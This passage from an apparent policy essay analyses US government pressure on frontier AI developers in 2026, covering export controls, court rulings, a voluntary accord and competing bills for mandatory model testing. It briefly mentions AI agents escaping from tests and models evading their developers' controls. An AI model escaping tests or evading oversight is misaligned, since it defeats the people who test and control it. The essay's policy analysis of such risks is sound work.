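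- In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
- A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't have that power already.

Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department could point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail because export rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release of it.

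On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick asking for his legal authority, evidence and criteria (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them by the same standard. In August, senators asked in a letter which public standards and legal powers the administration would use to restrict models in future (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

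No court has answered the legal question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The company might have struggled anyway, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger therefore cannot simply rely on cases such as *Appalachian Power* and would probably have to show that the department had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

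### A "de-facto licensing regime"

An unnamed person familiar with the events told Axios that the directive had created a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. An administration official partly supported this description, saying that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Executive Order 14409 contains no such requirement.

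On 26 June another developer, evidently OpenAI, announced that at the government's request it would first release its new models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company complained that such reviews were not sustainable, but there was no public directive against the company. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the distribution of their models if they did not follow the path in the June order.

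The 2026 arrangement lacks some ordinary features of licensing: developers have no published criteria, no deadline by which officials must decide and no appeal. But it seems to affect only a few companies with the most capable closed models, whereas a licensing statute could cover many more.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump next sought a public promise from the industry, and on 29 September he and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the leaders of several AI companies had signed a voluntary accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said its principles included reviewing internal controls, detecting problems with the technology, conducting internal risk reviews and using external auditors, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The White House had not released full details that day.

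Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase with no legal effect. Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Trump expected companies to be "policing each other", but a company that found a competitor skipping its audits would apparently have no way to enforce the promise. The accord also appears to have been written with later codification in mind. Congress would have to turn the commitments into law, and could then decide what counts as an adequate audit and who checks it.

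Until then, a signatory would mainly risk a lawsuit over false statements if it lied about an audit, or a penalty under SB 53 if it copied the commitments into its safety framework and then broke them. An external auditor might use the institutes' joint testing guide, but no known term of the accord requires it.

### When pressure becomes coercion

Under the First Amendment, officials may ask a company to do something, argue with it and criticise it in public, but they may not threaten it to punish or suppress speech. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York.

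The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that Vullo had privately offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's of London over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She had also published guidance urging insurers and banks to reconsider their links with the NRA. The court unanimously ruled that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, was unlawful coercion. It asked whether the listener could reasonably have understood her conduct as a threat, considering her tone, her power over the listener, the listener's reaction and whether she mentioned bad consequences.

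Several of these factors were present in June 2026. Officials gave Anthropic a short deadline, controlled export licences, and took action when the company did not comply. But *Vullo* protects speech, and asking for a test does not obviously suppress any. A developer could argue that a model's output is the developer's own speech, but the law is unsettled. The Florida judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was not prepared to accept that argument in May 2025. A developer would have a much stronger claim if officials punished it for publicly criticising the testing scheme.

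When no speech is involved, officials can usually lawfully threaten to use a power they have, as long as they do so for the purpose Congress intended. A food inspector may tell a restaurant to clean its kitchen or be closed. The threat is unlawful if the inspector has no power to close restaurants, or uses that power to settle a private quarrel. Whether remote access is an export therefore matters even if the Commerce Department never issues a directive, because it determines whether the department can lawfully threaten one.

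Even a company with a good case may gain little by suing. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Outsiders may also struggle to prove that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who could not show that pressure from officials had caused platforms to remove their posts. Legion LegalTech could point to a letter, but a customer who lost access to a model after a private telephone call might have no evidence that the government was responsible.

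### Two rulings on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Courts have examined the government's use of its purchasing powers against Anthropic in a separate dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using the models on government contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

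The Pentagon made two designations under separate statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

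The wording of the statutes may explain part of the conflict. One defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the other refers to "any person". An American company is hard to describe as an adversary merely for openly negotiating over a contract, but it is a person that could change how its own product works.

The California court treated the government's action as punishment for Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court's majority treated it as a security decision about a supplier. Judges usually give the government wide discretion over security, but the California ruling shows that they may still examine its motives. If the Pentagon excluded a developer for refusing to let it test a model, the Pentagon would probably have a better defence than it had against Anthropic. A buyer has an obvious security reason to avoid an untested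 product, and refusing a test is not normally a form of speech.

### What the disputes show about testing

None of these disputes began because a developer refused a government test or ignored a NIST guide.

| Event | Government power involved | Subject of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| June directive | Export controls | Safeguards on a model already released |
| OpenAI's limited release | None openly used | Who should get new models first |
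| Pentagon designation | Purchasing powers | What the military may do with a model |
| September accord | None | No open dispute |

Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to red-team Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. A source close to the company told Axios that it had also notified the government of the release date several times, and that the government had not objected. Voluntary testing did not protect Anthropic from losing its market for more than two weeks, and a private report from another company influenced the government more than the earlier tests did.

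The directive is good evidence that the government can use export law to stop a model's distribution within hours, even on a doubtful legal basis. The Pentagon case shows that a supplier can lose government business over its contract terms. It is much less clear that either power can force a reluctant developer to accept tests. No developer is known to have refused the 30-day review, so nobody outside the government knows whether a refusal would lead to an is-informed letter.

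There is better evidence that the pressure made an already cooperative developer offer more. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for government research. It had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years and had been discussing the new order with officials since the spring, so it might have promised some of this anyway. Bove notes that it also had a planned stock market listing to protect.

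Export law would be a poor substitute for a power to require tests. The June letter restricted only foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans without a licence or a test. The administration's framework also leaves out open models, and an export directive cannot recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

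## Whether testing should be voluntary or mandatory

Congress could pass a law requiring developers to test their models, instead of relying on access agreements and export controls. Opinion in Washington on such a law has changed more than once. OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS notes, but the federal government later grew more worried about overregulation. After AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, several members of Congress drafted bills to make testing mandatory.

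A testing law must settle whether developers have to test, whether they can choose the method, and whether officials or the company can decide to stop a release. Many objections to mandatory testing are to imposed methods rather than to the requirement itself. Much of the case for mandatory testing depends on someone being able to act on the results.

### The case for voluntary testing

The Trump administration is the most powerful defender of voluntary testing. It presented its June 2026 order as working "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

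The best argument for voluntary testing is that evaluators cannot yet measure danger reliably. Suppose officials review 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and their test catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones. On average they would flag 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so if they blocked every flagged model, about 70% of the blocked models would be safe. Supporters of a mandate can reply that a flag could lead to a second, more careful test instead of a ban.

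Institutes can also revise guides much faster than Congress can amend a statute. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, endorsed a bill that would make outside assessment compulsory, but said that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", in a release carried by Capitol Releases. A law that required testing but let a regulator update the methods would largely meet his objection to fixed rules.

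Companies may tell a partner things they would hide from a regulator. Aviation offers some support for this. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. American aviation also has compulsory aircraft certification and pilot licensing, so a country can keep a confidential channel alongside mandatory tests, provided that the people who receive the reports don't impose the penalties. CAISI would find it hard to keep those roles separate if Congress made it both the developers' partner and their regulator.

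Licensing might also protect large companies from competition. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of AI because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that governments should be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety regulation. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, varies its duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This helps start-ups, but a company about to cross the size threshold still faces a cost that its established rivals can absorb more easily.

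Vance warned in the same speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and many opponents of mandates fear losing ground to China. A month's delay could matter if the two countries' models are only a few months apart. But China regulates its developers too. Since 2023, it has required security assessments for many generative AI services offered to its public, although these focus on political content. Informal control can also burden developers, and Anthropic could have planned for a scheduled test more easily than for the sudden June directive.

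### The case for mandatory testing

Voluntary testing works least well for careless developers, because they can opt out. According to JURIST, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, objected that under Trump's order companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review". *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for a law requiring every AI company to accept independent monitors inside the company. Careful developers have a commercial reason to support such a law, because a rival that skips a month of tests can launch a month earlier.

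Defenders of the present system can point out that five leading American developers already have access agreements with CAISI, so the developers most likely to stay out may be foreign. American law would also struggle to reach those developers, especially if they release open weights.

Developers can also withdraw access after granting it, as the British government found in September 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had argued in 2024 that UK AISI needed a legal footing and could not rely on companies' goodwill. But a British statute could not have removed the American request that apparently led to the dispute. The argument for a legal footing is therefore stronger in the United States, where the leading developers and the government that wants to test them are subject to the same legislature.

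Under a voluntary agreement, a bad result creates no duty to act, which matters most when the remedy is to delay a launch. Mandatory testing does not solve this problem by itself. If a law required a test and then let the company release the model whatever the result, officials would know about the danger sooner but could do no more about it than they can now.

The public also has few ways to check what companies say about their own tests. In a letter to Senate leaders of 16 September 2026, published by ARI (2026), organisations including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" and compulsory independent audits. They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether companies kept their own commitments. Making tests and audits mandatory would not by itself give the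 public that insight. Under the EU's code of practice, for example, the AI Office sees far more than the public does.

### How well companies have kept their promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments at the White House, including internal and external testing of new models before release. Nine more companies had joined them a year later. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

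These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't explain how would score badly. The scores are weak evidence of what the companies did internally, but good evidence that outsiders could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four others signed later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, so 60% of the 20 signatories had published one, which was the easiest commitment to check. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, another non-profit, scored those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%.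 However, SaferAI's criteria go beyond what the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low score means that a framework is thin, but not necessarily that the company broke its promise.

Individual releases give more direct evidence:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on its safety about three weeks later. The company had called the first release experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.
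- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report the following month.

Google and OpenAI could each argue that they had kept their White House commitments, which called for reports on "significant" releases but let the companies decide which releases were significant. A large developer that repeated Google's three-week delay today could face a penalty under California's SB 53.

Access for government testers followed a similar course. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers supported government testing. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory that had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. Anthropic and OpenAI later let both the British and American institutes test unreleased models. Voluntary promises can evidently change what companies do, but they work slowly, and they work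 least well when they are vague or expensive to keep.

### How voluntary rules for the US power grid became law

Electricity companies in North America had a comparable system for almost 40 years. After a blackout in 1965, they set up what became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) to write technical standards for running the grid. NERC could not fine a company that ignored them. By the late 1990s, NERC was asking Congress for enforceable rules because competition had given companies more reason to spend less on reliability. The proposals stalled.

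On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. A software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room. The failure spread and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators for the two governments found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards, and their first recommendation was to make those standards mandatory, with penalties.

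Congress made reliability standards for the electric grid mandatory in 2005. NERC's successor still drafts the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must approve them and can send them back. The first 83 standards became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

Even then, some of the advice remained voluntary. After a freeze in 2011 shut down power stations in Texas, federal and NERC staff recommended that operators protect their equipment against cold, and NERC issued guidance on how to do it. Many operators did too little. In February 2021 another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. New mandatory rules on preparing for cold took effect in 2023.

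The grid differs from AI in ways that favour caution. Engineers already knew how to trim trees and insulate pipes, and utilities were used to regulation, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure uplift. But the grid's history is a counterexample to the claim that making standards compulsory takes them away from the people who understand the technology, since the same body went on writing them. It also suggests that legislators tend to act after a disaster, even when the people who wrote the guidance asked for enforcement years earlier.

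### Four designs for a federal law

Four proposals for testing frontier models were circulating in Washington in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The fourth is a draft that Anthropic shared privately and Politico published in October.

| Proposal | Who tests | By whose criteria | Who can block a release, and on what showing | Would institute guidance bind? |
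|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The developer's own framework, which the verifier judges | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Not directly, but it could shape the verifiers' licences |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Apparently the regulator's | The regulator, by withholding the approval every advanced model needs | Probably, if the regulator made it a condition of approval |
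| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards | Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Most likely, because officials could turn it into standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | No government criteria | A federal court, if Commerce proves an imminent risk above a high threshold | No |

Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its cosponsors. Under that version, each of the largest developers would retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable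 level. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. The department could still use the licences to apply the institutes' guidance. The joint guide of July 2026 is written for this kind of outside evaluator, so the department could judge a verifier incompetent for ignoring it.

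Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would go further and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors point out that it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. It would also reverse the burden of proof. Under the other designs, a model can be released unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, so an inconclusive test favours release. Under MONITOR, an inconclusive test could keep the model off the market. Immature testing methods would therefore burden developers most under MONITOR and endanger the public most under Anthropic's draft.

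Beyer wrote the SAFE AI Act draft with two other House members, Democrat Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. They released its text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before it released them. This would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a company's own tests. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. CAISI would then write both the advice and some of the orders, and its guides would probably stop using the word "consider".

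*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Sara Jacobs's office, describes a bill that would create civil penalties and emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors call it a floor on which states can build. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a victim might not need to use a testing guide to prove carelessness. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

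Anthropic's draft bill makes blocking a model much harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

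In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would give no special weight to its opinion or the evaluators'. The judge would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complains that the draft bill does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

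The draft would also override California's SB 53 and similar state laws, and it would never let the department set its own safety standards. State law would therefore no longer require developers to follow the guidance they write into their frameworks, and no federal duty would replace that requirement. The draft is the only one of the four designs that could leave the institutes' guides with less legal force than they have today.

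One argument for giving the decision to a judge is that a hearing in June would have forced officials to explain why they were restricting Anthropic's models. Hashim himself calls the executive branch capricious, and he credits the draft with good provisions on security and containment failures. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible and said the company had advocated them openly since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. But a company's bad experience with one rushed order better supports quick judicial review of such orders than requiring the government to win a lawsuit before it can act.

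According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws.

### Who should do the testing

Three of the four designs rely on private assessors, whose independence depends largely on who chooses and pays them. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

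An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports his concern. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their emissions. Chimney smoke is easier to measure than a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a client could do so even more easily.

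The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has proposed two ways to break this link. Its paper *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The proposal resembles the central fund in Gujarat, and it would suit the private verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills.

The other proposal, Liu's article for the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), addresses the voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the classified threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check for mistakes. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such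 as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers' money.

Under Liu's plan, federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. The plan would not make testing compulsory. It would also replace one kind of dependence with another, because a laboratory that relies on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to contradict the Pentagon or the NSA. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft might similarly hesitate to contradict the White House, given CAISI's informal reporting line to it.

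The White House has acted before Congress has chosen between these models. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Without a statute behind the deadline, a court could not enforce it against a developer that missed it, just as a court could not enforce the September accord.

Government testing would need far more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a mandatory test before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It adds that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from nothing. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year, including computing, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 25 people, or five at each developer, leaving nobody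 to write the guides.
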